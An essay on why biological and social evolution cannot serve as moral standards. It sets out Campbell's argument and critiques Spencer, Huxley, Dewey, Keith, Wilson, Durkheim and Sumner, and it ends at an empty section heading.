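# Why Evolution Cannot Set Moral Standards: The Case Against Normative Biologism and Normative Sociologism

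## Evolution, norms and Campbell's argument in outline

Normative biologism is the view that the products or direction of biological evolution are a standard for how people ought to act. Normative sociologism is the view that norms are right because social evolution produced them. Social evolution, or cultural evolution, is the gradual selection of customs, beliefs and institutions that people pass on by learning rather than through their genes. The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell rejected both views by name in 1979. His reasons and an older philosophical argument about facts and values make up the main case against them.

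Both views appear in everyday arguments. A town official gives a job to a nephew and defends the choice by saying that looking after one's relatives is only natural. A village elder tells a young couple to have as many children as they can, because their people have always obeyed the commandment "Be fruitful and multiply" and have prospered by doing so. In *A Naturalistic Theory of Archaic Moral Orders*, Campbell (1991) discussed both cases. He granted that favouring kin and having large families may once have been wise, but held that people today could still judge either a sin.

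The official's claim about nature is roughly true. People do favour their relatives, and biologists have a good account of why. But the official still needs a premise linking that fact to the conclusion that the nephew should get the job. Either favouring kin serves some purpose that the official and the objector share, or the fact that selection produced the tendency is reason enough by itself. The elder has to choose between the same two premises. The plausibility of the second depends partly on what selection does.

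### Selection in genes and in customs

In *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution*, his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Campbell (1975) named three requirements for adaptation by selection. The first is variation, which provides alternatives to select from. The second is selection, in which some variants consistently last or multiply more than others. The third is retention, which copies the surviving variants faithfully enough for small gains to accumulate. Campbell used the term "selective system" for the conditions that determine which variants survive.

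In organisms, mutation and the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction supply the variants. Neither process is more likely to produce a variant because it would be useful. Differences in survival and reproduction select among the variants, and the copying of genes at cell division retains them. Cells copy harmful genes as faithfully as helpful ones and, as Campbell pointed out, their repair machinery restores both equally well.

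Biologists define fitness as expected success in leaving copies, and small differences in it compound. Suppose one individual in a thousand carries a variant that leaves 1% more copies per generation than its rival. The ratio of the variant to the rival then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, or about 21,000 over a thousand generations. If nothing else changes, roughly 95% of the population ends up with the variant. The result is an adaptation, a trait that exists because selection favoured earlier versions of it. The arithmetic is the same whether the trait is kind or cruel, so it applies equally to a gene that makes parents more attentive and to one that makes males kill their rivals' young.

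Customs can meet the same three requirements, though less neatly. They vary readily because people misremember what their elders taught them, improvise, and try things out. Campbell attributed their retention to upbringing, reward and punishment, imitation, authority and the pressure to conform. He admitted that these are less rigid than the copying of genes, but they can be very strong. Some styles of flaked spear point, for example, stayed the same for tens of thousands of years.

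Selection is the hard part to explain. Much of the selection of tools and weapons depends on how well they physically work, and a hunter can often see which of two blades cuts better. Nobody can test a rule against lying or a belief in an afterlife that way. Campbell therefore needed selection among whole groups to explain moral norms, forms of organisation and religious beliefs. Groups with more effective customs might conquer or convert their neighbours, or look prosperous enough that the neighbours copied them. This doesn't require anyone to die, but it can go wrong because imitators may copy a feature that had nothing to do with the success.

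Campbell illustrated the idea of a group-level trait with small-group experiments that the psychologist Alex Bavelas began. Six people each held a few playing cards and together had to assemble the single best poker hand. In some groups messages could travel only around a circle, in some everyone could reach everyone, and in some all messages went through one central member. The groups with a central member did clearly better, even when that member was the least competent of the six. Over repeated rounds the fully connected groups drifted towards the same pattern. This useful pattern is a property of the group that no member has alone.

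Campbell thought selection among groups had shaped morality, mainly because complex urban societies arose independently about half a dozen times, from Peru to China, and seemed to him to have preached much the same virtues. That evidence is indirect, and by 1991 he was listing obstacles to such selection. Groups are few, last a long time, and differ in many customs at once, so selection can hardly single out one custom.

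Campbell had also accepted a rival explanation of shared customs from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) models cultural change mathematically. If learners copy whatever the majority does, small and fairly isolated groups become nearly uniform in a dozen generations or so, in useless customs as well as useful ones. Anthropologist friends had once challenged Campbell with the case of two neighbouring peoples who both lived by growing yams in the same mosquito-ridden country. One killed twins at birth, while the other gave them special treatment and raised them to be shamans. On Boyd and Richerson's model, neither custom has to be an adaptation to anything. The fact that a people has always done something is therefore poor evidence that it ever helped them, which weakens the elder's plea before any moral question comes up.

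Evolution has no built-in direction either. In an October 1974 talk, *The Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution*, Campbell (1975) contrasted two ways of using evolutionary theory to think about the future. The first, which he illustrated with the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, finds a trend towards higher integration in the course of evolution and projects it forward. The second, which Campbell preferred, looks at the mechanism and predicts improvement only where someone can name a selection pressure that would produce it. He doubted that anyone could do this for modern states, because there are too few of them and each is so large a part of the others' surroundings that every change alters the conditions of selection. He thought natural selection was much more likely to be at work on neighbourhood laundries than on nations.

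### Explaining, advising and setting goals

People who bring evolution into moral argument may be making any of three claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The first is that evolution explains why people hold the moral views they do. *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that many people believe they have especially strict duties to their families, a belief that an inherited tendency to favour kin may partly explain. "Morality" here is used in an empirical sense, for judgments, feelings and behaviour that scientists can study. In its normative sense, the word refers to how people ought to live, whether or not anyone does. Explaining morality in the empirical sense does not settle what morality in the normative sense requires. The tendency to kill step-children is probably an adaptation in a number of species, but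 if it were also one in humans, that would not give anyone a reason to do it. The evolutionary explanation may also be incomplete, since parents may care for their children partly from instinct and partly because they see good reason to.

A second claim is that evolutionary facts help people reach goals they already have. Campbell proposed choosing an ultimate goal without trying to prove it, such as the continuance of human life under humane conditions, and then looking to science for ways to achieve it. He called such advice mediational ethics. For example, a town that wants to hire fairly and knows that officials tend to favour their relatives will keep uncles off the panel when a nephew applies. Here an evolutionary fact supports a rule against a tendency that evolution produced.

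The third claim is that evolution itself sets the goals. On this view, the nephew should have the job because selection built the preference for kin (normative biologism proper), or the couple should have ten children because the custom survived (normative sociologism proper). One way to tell these claims from advice is to imagine that the listener gives up the goal. Advice about how to hire fairly doesn't apply to a town that does not care about fairness, but a standard is supposed to bind people whatever they want.

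German writers use "normativer Biologismus" as a critical label for much the same position. Heinrich (2004), in *Gesellschaft >am langen Band der Gene< (E.O. Wilson)*, used it in a discussion of sociobiology, the study of social behaviour in the light of evolution. In his account, Gerhard Vollmer and Christian Vogel use the field to explore the conditions under which moral behaviour occurs, while Franz M. Wuketits and Eckart Voland inflate it into a normative biologism. Heinrich also complained that sociobiologists mostly present their theory as description and never properly analyse how it relates to norms, though they sometimes draw moral conclusions openly and sometimes convey norms through a tone of superior scientific authority. Because he and Campbell both use the term for something they oppose, it could be applied unfairly to a writer who was only explaining.

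### Campbell's route to the argument

Campbell (1916–1996) made his name in research methods rather than moral philosophy, and people who evaluate public policy came to rely on his book *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical page *Donald T. Campbell*, his most important contribution was the idea of "blind variation and selective retention", the general model of selection behind everything he wrote about morals. He did most of his major work during 26 years at Northwestern University, as the obituary *Donald T. Campbell* notes, and finished his career at Lehigh University.

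Anyone who reads Campbell's 1975 presidential address first might take him for a defender of normative sociologism. He gave it in Chicago that August and spent much of it scolding his fellow psychologists for siding with impulse against traditional restraint. He argued that religious and moral traditions contain "recipes for living" that hundreds of generations have tried out, and that these may be better tested than anything psychologists have to offer. He recommended starting from the assumption that they contain some wisdom.

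But evidence can overturn this presumption. Campbell wrote that psychologists owe tradition "a grudging, skeptical respect rather than a gullible awe". The people who hand down a tradition do not know which parts of it work, so they preserve the useless parts along with the useful ones. Even the parts that did work were adapted to conditions that may no longer exist. His example was military patriotism, which he regarded as a universal product of social evolution but judged to have been made obsolete by modern weapons. He thought most other social adaptations were still valid, but added that this judgment was questionable too.

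Campbell (1979) turned these qualifications into an outright rejection of both views in *Comments on the sociobiology of ethics and moralizing*. The abstract states the rejection and its grounds in a few sentences, and the two 1975 texts give the reasoning more fully.

### The case in three premises

With the philosophical argument added, the case runs as follows.

1. Adaptations, whether biological or social, fit the environments in which selection produced them, and those environments may no longer exist.
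2. Where the members of a cooperating group compete with one another to leave offspring, selection limits how much self-sacrificing behaviour biological evolution can produce.
3. Facts about what evolution has produced do not, by themselves, yield any conclusion about what people ought to do.

Premises 1 and 3 count against both normative biologism and normative sociologism, while Premise 2 counts only against biologism. Campbell held that complex human societies grew out of social evolution, and that their moral rules had to restrain the selfishness that competition between individuals keeps selecting for. A limit on what genes can produce is therefore no objection to custom and, if anything, supports it.

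Campbell emphasizes the first two premises, and the 1979 abstract bases the rejection on them alone. Premise 2 is more open to challenge than premise 1. Campbell warned his audience that no scientific consensus supported his conclusions about altruism and culture, and that he had already changed his mind once on a crucial part of the argument and might do so again.

Premise 3 comes from David Hume, who in the eighteenth century questioned the step from "is" to "ought", and from G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that "good" does not mean the same as any natural property. Campbell accepted the point but found the philosophers W. S. Quillian and Antony Flew "needlessly negative" for objecting that evolutionary ethics supplies no logical grounds for moral norms, since he thought no other ethical theory supplies them either. He was content to say that nobody can prove human survival is a worthy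 goal, and to continue the argument with those who had chosen it.

The premises also apply to different opponents. Premises 1 and 2 have force for people who already want something, such as survival, cooperation or a humane life, and hope that evolution will show them how to achieve it. Someone who holds that whatever selection favours is good by definition can accept premise 2 and conclude that altruism is good only as far as selection favours it. That person can also avoid premise 1 by taking whatever raises fitness now as the standard, instead of old adaptations. Only premise 3 counts against this position. But premise 3 does not answer a more modest opponent, who agrees that evolution proves nothing about values and still trusts instinct or custom as the best available guide to ends that everyone shares. The argument against that opponent has to rely on Campbell's two premises, and therefore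 on how selection has in fact worked.

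## Appeals to biological evolution as a moral standard

Writers who take biological evolution as a moral standard have meant different things by it. Some hold that conduct is better the further it lies along the path evolution has taken. Others appeal to evolution's products, such as the instincts that selection has built into people. A third group uses fitness, the criterion of natural selection, as the moral standard, so that whatever survives and multiplies is best. An objection to one of these views may not apply to the others. For example, if evolution has no overall direction, that is a problem for the first view but not for the third.

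### Evolved conduct and pleasure

Herbert Spencer (1820–1903), who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", worked out the fullest nineteenth-century version in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). According to Fieser's *Evolution and Ethics* (2001), its central idea is that ethics is the last stage in the evolution of conduct. Spencer defined conduct as acts adjusted to ends, and he thought the adjustment improved as animals became more complex. A microscopic animal swims about at random and usually starves or gets eaten within hours. A cod has to lay a million eggs for two of its young to reach breeding age. An elephant finds food at a distance, defends itself and looks after its calf. Spencer measured the result by multiplying the length of a life by its breadth, the amount of activity in it. An oyster may live longer than a cuttlefish, but it is much less active.

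His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. As conduct evolves, it serves three ends better: preserving one's own life, raising offspring, and allowing or helping others to do the same.
2. People call conduct good when it serves these ends and bad when it defeats them.
3. So the conduct that people call good is the more evolved conduct.
4. Conduct that increases life is good only if life brings more pleasure than pain, and on the whole it does.
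5. So conduct is better the more evolved it is.

The first premise includes other people because Spencer regarded predation and war as imperfect adjustments. A hawk feeds its young by killing other birds' young, so its success means failure for those birds. He therefore thought conduct could become fully evolved only in a permanently peaceful society whose members also helped one another.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Spencer thought that if cuts and bruises felt pleasant and made people stronger, nobody would condemn assault, and he concluded that good conduct is good because of the pleasure it brings. G. E. Moore replied that this made Spencer a hedonist, for whom evolution could at most indicate where pleasure lies. Spencer's official standard is the evolutionary trend, but the trend has authority only as long as it brings pleasure. If a further stage of evolution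 made everyone miserable, he would have to call it a change for the worse.

Spencer is better known for a cruder doctrine, that society should let the weak perish. This reputation has some basis in *Social Statics* (1851), where he opposed state aid to people who could not support themselves and wrote of those unfit to live that "it is best they should die". Ruse (2020), in *Building blocks of morality*, quotes his complaint in the same book that well-meaning reformers encourage the reckless and incompetent to multiply. These passages are harsh, but as Fieser points out, Spencer was asking the government to stand aside, not to get rid of anyone, and he later wrote of a duty of "positive beneficence" towards the sick, the poor, the abused and the lonely. Ruse adds that Spencer probably wrote the 1851 book before he became an evolutionist, and that he later deplored spending on armaments and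 hoped that trade would bring nations together. In *The Data of Ethics* he predicted that people would become so unselfish that they would have to stop themselves from taking more than their share of the pleasure of helping.

Some writers did defend the cruder doctrine. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie defended competition in 1889, arguing that it ensures the survival of the fittest, and the Yale sociologist William Graham Sumner wrote that a drunkard in the gutter was just where he ought to be. Both used survival as the test, without relying on Spencer's peaceful final stage or his calculations of pleasure and pain.

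### Opposing the cosmic process

Thomas Henry Huxley, the biologist who had done most to defend Darwin in public, attacked the "ethics of evolution" in his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in 1893. He had little doubt that moral feelings had evolved, but he objected that immoral feelings had evolved too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Anyone who wants to keep the philanthropist's feelings and restrain the murderer's therefore needs a standard other than evolution to tell them apart. Huxley compared this to the sense of beauty. He expected science to explain one day how that sense evolved, but he did not think the explanation would make anything look more or less beautiful.

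Huxley blamed a second mistake on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best". What counts as fit depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. If it grew much hotter, the Thames valley might suit only the creatures of a tropical jungle. In both cases the survivors would be the fittest, but nobody would think the world had morally improved. This is an objection to Carnegie and Sumner, whose reasoning implies that the surviving lichens would be better.

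Huxley also gave Spencer's followers two reasons to worry about the trend. He held that suffering increases as animals become more complex and is greatest in civilised human beings, though he allowed that civilisation also multiplies pleasures. If he was right, nobody can assume that more evolved conduct brings a larger surplus of pleasure. He also expected the earth's long period of progress to give way eventually to decline, which anyone who took the trend as a standard would then have to approve of.

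Huxley proposed working against what he called the cosmic process, which among living things takes the form of a struggle for existence. Human beings had won that struggle partly through cunning and ferocity, qualities they shared with "the ape and the tiger". In an organised society these qualities became defects, and the law now punishes many of the acts they lead to. Huxley called the restraint of self-assertion by law, custom and sympathy the "ethical process". Its aim is to fit as many people as possible to survive. He also argued against a political view, the "fanatical individualism" that questioned whether a community may make a member contribute to its upkeep.

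The lecture startled people who thought of Huxley as evolution's chief spokesman. Seth wrote the same year, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, that its conclusion had the air of a recantation, and noted that Spencer had already criticised it. If human beings are wholly products of evolution, it is hard to see how any part of them could be independent of it and oppose it. Huxley addressed this in a note to the printed text, where he wrote that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of the cosmic process, just as the governor that regulates a steam engine is part of the engine. Bees, birds and mammals already live in societies that check the self-assertion of their members.

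The note removes the contradiction, but it makes some of the lecture look overstated. Huxley had said that virtue is opposed "in all respects" to what brings success in the struggle for existence, yet he listed sociability among the qualities that had brought human beings success. Taken literally, the remark would also make evolution a moral standard in reverse, with right conduct being whatever natural selection works against. But his argument about the thief and the philanthropist implies that neither following evolution nor opposing it can settle which of them we should imitate.

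The American philosopher John Dewey (1898), in *Evolution and Ethics*, challenged the supposed opposition between nature and morals. By then Huxley had added an essay comparing society to a garden. The gardener pulls up the weeds that suit the soil, builds walls, enriches the ground and plants what he likes, and if he stops working, the weeds return. Dewey accepted the comparison but argued that the gardener is using one part of nature to control another, rather than fighting nature as a whole, because sunlight, water and manure are natural too.

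Dewey then used Huxley's point about lichens against him. If fitness depends on conditions, the conditions for human beings now include society, with its habits, demands and ideals, and a ruthless person may do badly there. Dewey imagined a chief in an early group who has to decide whether to kill the old and the sick so that the group can fight better. The chief refuses, saying that looking after the helpless will teach the group to plan ahead and bind its members together, and that such a group will beat its rivals. Kindness can therefore be an advantage in the struggle that Huxley set against it.

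Dewey extended this to selection itself. Schools and public opinion encourage some ways of acting and discourage others within a single lifetime, and he saw no difference in principle between this process and natural selection, though he allowed that others might use the term more narrowly. He thought the impulses of the ape and the tiger were neither good nor bad in themselves. They were fit for earlier conditions, and moral effort consists largely in adapting them to present ones. This comes close to the first premise Campbell stated eighty years later.

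Dewey's reply succeeds against the idea that selection always favours the brute. It is less convincing where he says that the only standard of the best is what maintains existing social conditions "in their integrity". In a society built on slavery, an abolitionist is badly adapted and a threat to those conditions. Dewey partly answers this by including future changes among the conditions a person must fit. But then whether the abolitionist is right depends on whether slavery is going to last. The chief's speech has a similar weakness, because it shows that caring for the sick may be advantageous but not what the chief should do if it isn't.

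### Survival of the group and the case for war

In *Essays on Human Evolution* (1946), the anatomist and anthropologist Arthur Keith argued, against Huxley, that the struggle which shaped humanity was between tribes, as Darwin had supposed, and that members of each tribe cooperated to win it. Sympathy within the tribe and hostility toward other tribes were therefore equally old and equally products of evolution. Keith found late in his work that Spencer had reached much the same view and had called the two attitudes the codes of amity and enmity.

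Keith was already notorious for applying this to war. In a 1931 address at the University of Aberdeen, he said that nature keeps her human orchard healthy by pruning, and that war is her pruning hook. Time reported that the anthropologist Franz Boas had replied to the remark. Keith did not back down, and in July the Greymouth Evening Star's *Poetic Critic* (1931) quoted him as saying that war kills the best of a nation's youth without affecting the stock, and that a nation unwilling to sacrifice its life will cease to exist. In *Letters to the Editor*, Keith also quoted his own warning that people would feel an "overmastering antipathy" to securing peace by merging the races.

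His argument, in its later form, has four steps.

1. Human evolution works through competition between groups that carry different assortments of genes.
2. A group's genes can work out their effects only if the group stays separate and intact for many generations.
3. Hostility to outsiders, and war in the last resort, keeps a group separate and intact.
4. So war serves human evolution.

To conclude from this that nations ought to fight, Keith would also have to assume that whatever serves evolution is good. In 1931 he talked as if this were obvious, but by 1946 he had rejected it. He now called the pruning hook an ill-chosen simile and preferred to describe war as the "life-preserver of nations". He also said that the hostile side of tribal feeling was good from an evolutionary point of view but evil in any conceivable system of ethics. His main example was Nazi Germany, whose policies of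 isolation and conquest he regarded as evolutionary doctrine in action. He condemned its treatment of the Jews and concluded that evolution could not supply an ethics. He took the Nazis' racial theory far too seriously as an account of how evolution works, but his conclusion doesn't depend on his biology.

He was not entirely consistent even then. He wrote that a law that brought human beings out of the jungle "cannot be altogether bad", and he compared Germany's obedience to it with a drunkard's habits and Britain's with a temperate man's. He thus gave the law of evolution some moral credit, provided that people follow it in moderation.

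Where Keith has a standard, it is fitness applied to nations. Its factual premises are doubtful even before ethics is considered. Keith himself reported that the zoologist Peter Chalmers Mitchell had objected in 1915 that Europe's political borders do not follow racial types, and had found nothing in Darwin's phrase "the struggle for existence" to justify war. Darwin had observed that conscription exposes the finest young men to death and leaves feebler ones at home to marry. Campbell's doubt about selection among modern states, which are few and closely entangled, also applies here. Keith's most persuasive point was that a country which refuses to resist an invader will lose its independence. That gives people who value their independence a reason to fight, but the reason does not depend on evolution.

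### Choosing a direction

Keith wrote his essays partly in answer to the Cambridge biologist C. H. Waddington, who argued in the journal *Nature* in 1941 that science could now formulate the principles of ethics. Waddington thought science's job was to discover the direction of evolution, and that whatever helps evolution in that direction is good and whatever hinders it is bad. Several scientists supported him, including the zoologist Julian Huxley, grandson of Thomas Henry Huxley.

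Waddington thought that Christ's ethical principles had furthered human evolution and would continue to. Keith replied that evolution had worked through cruelty on a vast scale, and that Waddington was imposing an ethics on evolution while claiming to find one there. Keith's reply seems right as far as it goes, because anyone who counts only the gentle parts of evolution's record as its real direction has already used a moral standard to select them.

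Julian Huxley's version was more careful. In *Evolution* (1942), in a passage that Keith quotes, he wrote that the apparent purpose in evolution is a product of blind forces and that purposes in life "are made, not found". He gave his Romanes Lecture in 1943, fifty years after his grandfather's. *Evolution and ethics, 1893-1943* (Huxley and Huxley, 1947) combines their work. Julian Huxley argued that evolution has gone in many directions, one of which leads to higher levels of organisation and so to new possibilities of action and experience. That direction has produced human beings, who find some of these possibilities valuable for their own sake. He called it the most desirable direction, and inferred that it is right to realise such possibilities more fully, to respect individuals, and to keep society open to further development.

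This too is an appeal to a trend, but only one of several. His grandfather's lecture notes include another. *Lernaea*, a parasitic relative of active, many-limbed animals, has become limbless and worm-like, and such simplification is common among parasites. Julian Huxley could answer Ruse's general objection that evolution has no direction by saying that he needed only a path that some lineages had taken. But he still had to say why people should follow that path rather than the parasite's. His answer was that it leads to experiences worth having. If so, the reason to follow the path is the value of those experiences, and the history of life shows only that they could be reached.

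### Survival of the gene pool

The Harvard biologist Edward O. Wilson revived the argument in *Sociobiology* (1975), where he suggested that it was time to take ethics "temporarily from the hands of the philosophers". Spencer had hoped for a final harmony, but Wilson, as Fieser explains, thought that selection had left people with conflicting loyalties to themselves, their families and their tribes, and that evolution would never resolve the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to handing ethics over to biologists because scientific explanations of morality often rest on disputed philosophical assumptions, so biologists working alone would still be doing philosophy, but less carefully than philosophers do.

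In *On Human Nature* (1978), Wilson proposed three values, the first being the survival of human genes as a common pool over the generations. Sexual reproduction breaks up each person's genes, so a child carries half of a given parent's, a grandchild about a quarter, and a descendant ten generations on about one part in a thousand. Wilson argued that it makes little sense to care about one's own line of descent, because it soon dissolves into the pool. His second value was genetic diversity, since rare talents can appear in any family, and his third was universal human rights. He argued that rights suit us because we are mammals, who strive first for our own reproductive success and cooperate somewhat grudgingly, whereas a rational ant would find the idea of individual freedom evil.

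The survival of the gene pool differs from fitness, because a variant can spread by outbreeding its rivals even if it makes the whole population more likely to die out. Wilson therefore did not simply adopt evolution's criterion. The argument about dissolving lineages gives a reason to look after the pool only to people who want their genes to last, which makes it an example of what Campbell called mediational ethics. Only the defence of rights rests on a product of evolution, our mammalian nature, and it is open to the older Huxley's objection, since mammals also inherit dispositions that rights exist to restrain.

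The philosopher Philip Kitcher sorted out these claims in the 1990s in an essay called *Four Ways of "Biologicizing" Ethics*. He distinguished four projects:

- explaining how people came to have moral concepts and make moral judgments;
- supplying facts which, together with moral principles that people already accept, lead to conclusions they had not drawn;
- settling what ethics is about and whether it is objective;
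- discovering new fundamental moral principles.

Kitcher accepts the first two projects and rejects the other two as Wilson pursued them. Wilson's account of conflicting loyalties is a proposed explanation and can be judged by the evidence. He also suggested that philosophers' moral intuitions come from the emotional centres of the brain, and he meant this to show something about the status of ethics. He later went further with Michael Ruse and called morality an illusion. But where an intuition comes from does not by itself settle whether it is correct.

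If Wilson means the value of the gene pool to rest on biology alone, it belongs to the last project. Kitcher thought Wilson had given no good reason to accept this attempt to draw moral principles from evolution, which differed from the one Robert Richards had defended. He also described a case in which it leads to something terrible. Suppose that after a catastrophe the human gene pool will survive only if two people have a child, and one of them refuses. If people must do whatever the pool's survival requires, the other would have to use force.

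Wilson might answer that he also listed human rights, and that the refusal must be respected. He would then need a way to decide which value takes priority when they conflict. The two survivors can learn from biology what will happen to the gene pool if no child is born, but not whether that outcome would justify the use of force.

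## Appeals to social evolution as a moral standard

A village elder urging a young couple to obey the commandment to have many children tells them that his people have always obeyed it, that they have prospered by doing so, and that the couple ought to obey it too. He is claiming that the norm survived, that it helped the group, and that it is right.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A historian can establish that a norm survived. Showing that it helped requires defining what counts as help and comparing the people who followed it with similar people who did not. Showing that it is right also requires a moral premise. Normative sociologists usually argue that the norm would not have lasted unless it helped, and that whatever helps the group is right. Both steps can fail. People who copy the majority can keep a useless custom going indefinitely, as the yam growers may have done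 with their treatment of twins. A custom may also help a group by ruining some of its members.

Émile Durkheim, William Graham Sumner and Friedrich Hayek all came close to this reasoning, but each also wrote passages that count against it.

### Durkheim and the health of societies

In *The Rules of Sociological Method*, first published in French in 1895, Durkheim (1982) wanted to show that science can tell people what to aim at as well as how to achieve it. His opponents held that science can only find means to ends that people choose on other grounds. He replied that there are always several routes to a goal, some quicker, cheaper or more certain than others, so a science that cannot choose between goals cannot choose between routes either. That conclusion does not follow. A town that wants a bridge may prefer the cheap design to the quick one because it also wants low taxes, and an engineer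 who knows both goals can advise it without a science of ends.

Durkheim started his own solution from an analogy with medicine. He wrote that health is good and sickness is bad, for societies as for individuals. If sociologists could find an objective sign of social health, they could give practical advice without relying on anyone's ideals.

Durkheim considered several signs of disease and rejected them. Pain is not a reliable sign, because hunger and childbirth hurt and neither is a disease. Nor is a reduced chance of survival, since infants and old people are more likely to die than other people, and many of them are healthy. Survival is even harder to use as a test for societies. A doctor can compare the death rate of a thousand people with rheumatism to the average, but a sociologist has only a few societies of each type to compare and cannot say even roughly when a society is born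 or dies. So people fall back on their convictions, and may diagnose either the remains of religious faith or its loss as a disease, depending on whether they are believers.

Durkheim defined normality by frequency. He considered a social fact normal for a type of society, at a given stage of its development, if it occurs in the average society of that type at that stage, and he called exceptional forms pathological. He thought normality varies between types of society as it does between species, since what is normal for a mollusc is not normal for a vertebrate. People should therefore, in his view, stop judging an institution or a moral maxim as good or bad for all societies alike.

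So far this only defines "normal". To connect it with health, Durkheim argued that the most widespread forms must also be the most advantageous, at least taken together, because otherwise nobody could explain how they had lasted in such varied circumstances. This infers usefulness from survival, yet a few pages earlier he had said that sociologists cannot measure whether a particular custom lengthens a society's life. If they cannot, they have not measured whether widespread customs generally do. Customs can also spread by conquest or conformity.

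Durkheim's best-known example was crime. Every society has some, so he considered a certain amount normal. Even in a monastery full of saints, he argued, faults that ordinary people overlook would cause the scandal that crimes cause elsewhere. He also thought crime was useful, because moral feelings strong enough to prevent all of it would be too rigid to change. Socrates was a criminal under Athenian law, and Durkheim called his condemnation "entirely just". Yet in Durkheim's view, Socrates' independence of thought prepared the way for a new morality, which the Athenians needed because their old traditions no longer suited the way they lived.

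It is hard to see how Durkheim's idea of normality could have guided a juror at the trial of Socrates, since Durkheim considered both the offence and the verdict normal and thought well of both. In a note he said that people should go on abhorring crime, just as they hate pain, although pain is a normal function of the body. That is sensible, but it means that a fact can be normal without deserving approval.

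### When a normal practice is out of date

Durkheim also saw that a practice may be both general and obsolete. In periods of transition, it can persist throughout a type of society from "blind habit" after the conditions that supported it have gone. He proposed a procedure for such cases.

1. Establish by observation that the practice is general.
2. Find the conditions that made it general in the past.
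3. Check whether those conditions still hold.

For Durkheim, a practice is normal if the conditions that made it widespread still hold, and pathological if they have changed, however universal it may be. His example was the unorganised state of economic life in Europe. If it belonged to the older kind of society he called segmentary, made up of separate units such as local districts, it had become pathological, because that structure was dying out.

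Durkheim's procedure handles the elder's case well. Suppose large families became the custom in his village when half the children died young and there was land to spare. Once most children live and the land has run out, the custom is pathological by Durkheim's rules, even if every family in the district still follows it. This is close to Campbell's first premise.

But this repair changes the standard. If a universal practice can be sick, then a practice is healthy because it fits present conditions, not because it is common. Durkheim had declined to use adaptation as his test, partly because it would require a principle for deciding which of two adaptations is more perfect, and he does not supply one here. He also admitted that the procedure requires an almost complete explanation of the practice, so sociologists can use it only when their science is well advanced. Yet they need it most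 for the newest societies, the ones his readers lived in, because no earlier society of the same type has run its course and could serve as a comparison.

Suppose sociologists could apply Durkheim's rules for deciding what is normal in a society anyway. Slavery was general in the Greek cities of Socrates' time, and the conditions behind it still held, since wars still supplied captives and the cities still lived partly off their work. By Durkheim's rules, slavery was therefore normal and part of a Greek city's health. Concluding that a slave ought to put up with it requires the further premise that the city's health matters more than what happens to the slave. Doctors don't face this problem when they judge a liver by what it does for the body, because a liver, unlike a slave, has no life of its own to lead.

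Durkheim made another concession that weakens the standard. He was certain that widespread arrangements are more useful than rare ones, but not that they are the most useful possible. He saw no reason to think that people have tried every combination, and wrote that some untried ones may be much better. In a note, he addressed the question of why societies should not aim for those instead. He argued that the question is theoretical because societies seldom reach even the normal state, and that anyone who wants to improve on the normal must first know what it is. He added that an improvement that matched no existing tendency would not be desirable, because it would add nothing to happiness.

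By appealing to happiness, Durkheim judges normal institutions by a standard other than their normality, much as Spencer had measured evolved conduct by the pleasure it brings. If happiness decides whether a change is worth having, it can also decide whether the normal state is worth keeping.

He ended the chapter by saying that a statesman, like a doctor, should prevent or cure illness rather than drive society violently towards an attractive ideal. This has some merit as a warning against revolution. But doctors usually treat patients who agree that they want to get well, whereas Greek slaves and their masters would have wanted different treatments for their society.

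### Sumner and the mores

Sumner, who had written that the drunkard in the gutter was where he ought to be, published *Folkways* in 1906. Folkways are habits that grow up unplanned in a group when many people with the same needs copy one another's ways of meeting them. Sumner calls these habits mores, the Latin word for customs, when people believe that they serve the group's welfare and that it is wrong to depart from them.

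He thought a custom could survive without being useful, and he collected examples that had begun with a bad inference. Some people in the Nicobar Islands died just after they had started to make pottery, and the islanders gave up the craft for good. An Arctic hunter who happened to be holding a ham bone when he killed a seal carried one on every later hunt. Other customs seemed to him plainly harmful, such as one southern African people's refusal to eat goat, although goats were the most numerous livestock in the district. He also thought that chiefs, priests and kings had often used the group's own power to force people into arrangements that served the rulers.

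Sumner wrote that in the folkways "whatever is, is right", and he headed a chapter with the claim that the mores can make anything right. He may have been describing how people think. Those who grow up with a custom treat it as the measure of right and seldom ask whether the custom itself is right. That is largely true, but it leaves open what they should do. Or he may have been making a moral claim, that the custom is right for them because they have it. Sumner mostly wrote as an observer, but he also wrote that we must regard everything in the mores of a time and place as justified for that time and place, which is hard to read as observation alone.

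The philosopher James Tufts, in his 1907 *Review of Folkways by William Graham Sumner*, asked what gives the mores their authority. Sumner sometimes attributed it to habit and sometimes to the ancestors, whose authority seemed in places to rest on fear of their ghosts. Habit or fear might explain why people obey, but neither gives them a good reason to. A man who keeps a custom because he thinks his grandfather's ghost will punish him otherwise has a motive, but if there is no ghost, he is wrong about what will happen if he stops.

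The difference between the two readings matters in the case of slavery. Sumner traced its origins to the love of dominion, the hatred of labour and the wish to get something for nothing. But he also wrote that in the American South the mores had been "those of slavery in full and satisfactory operation", with religious and philosophical ideas to match. If the mores determine what is right, slavery was right in Georgia in 1850. In *The Mores of the Present and the Future*, Sumner counted opposition to slavery, monogamy and democracy among the leading features of civilised mores in his own day, so by then slavery was wrong. On this view, Georgians changed their customs without correcting a mistake, because each generation was right by the customs of its time.

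Enslaved people can hardly have found slavery "satisfactory", and in some Southern states they were the majority. Anyone who says that Southern society approved of slavery is counting the owners and leaving out the slaves. Sumner himself warned that when people talk about the interests of society, they often mean the interests of a ruling clique. It is also unclear which society's mores count. The Northern states had given up slavery, and in Sumner's account they imposed emancipation on the South by war and against its mores. Before anyone can judge by custom whether slavery was right in Georgia, they have to decide whether the relevant custom is Georgia's or that of the United States.

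### The reformer's position

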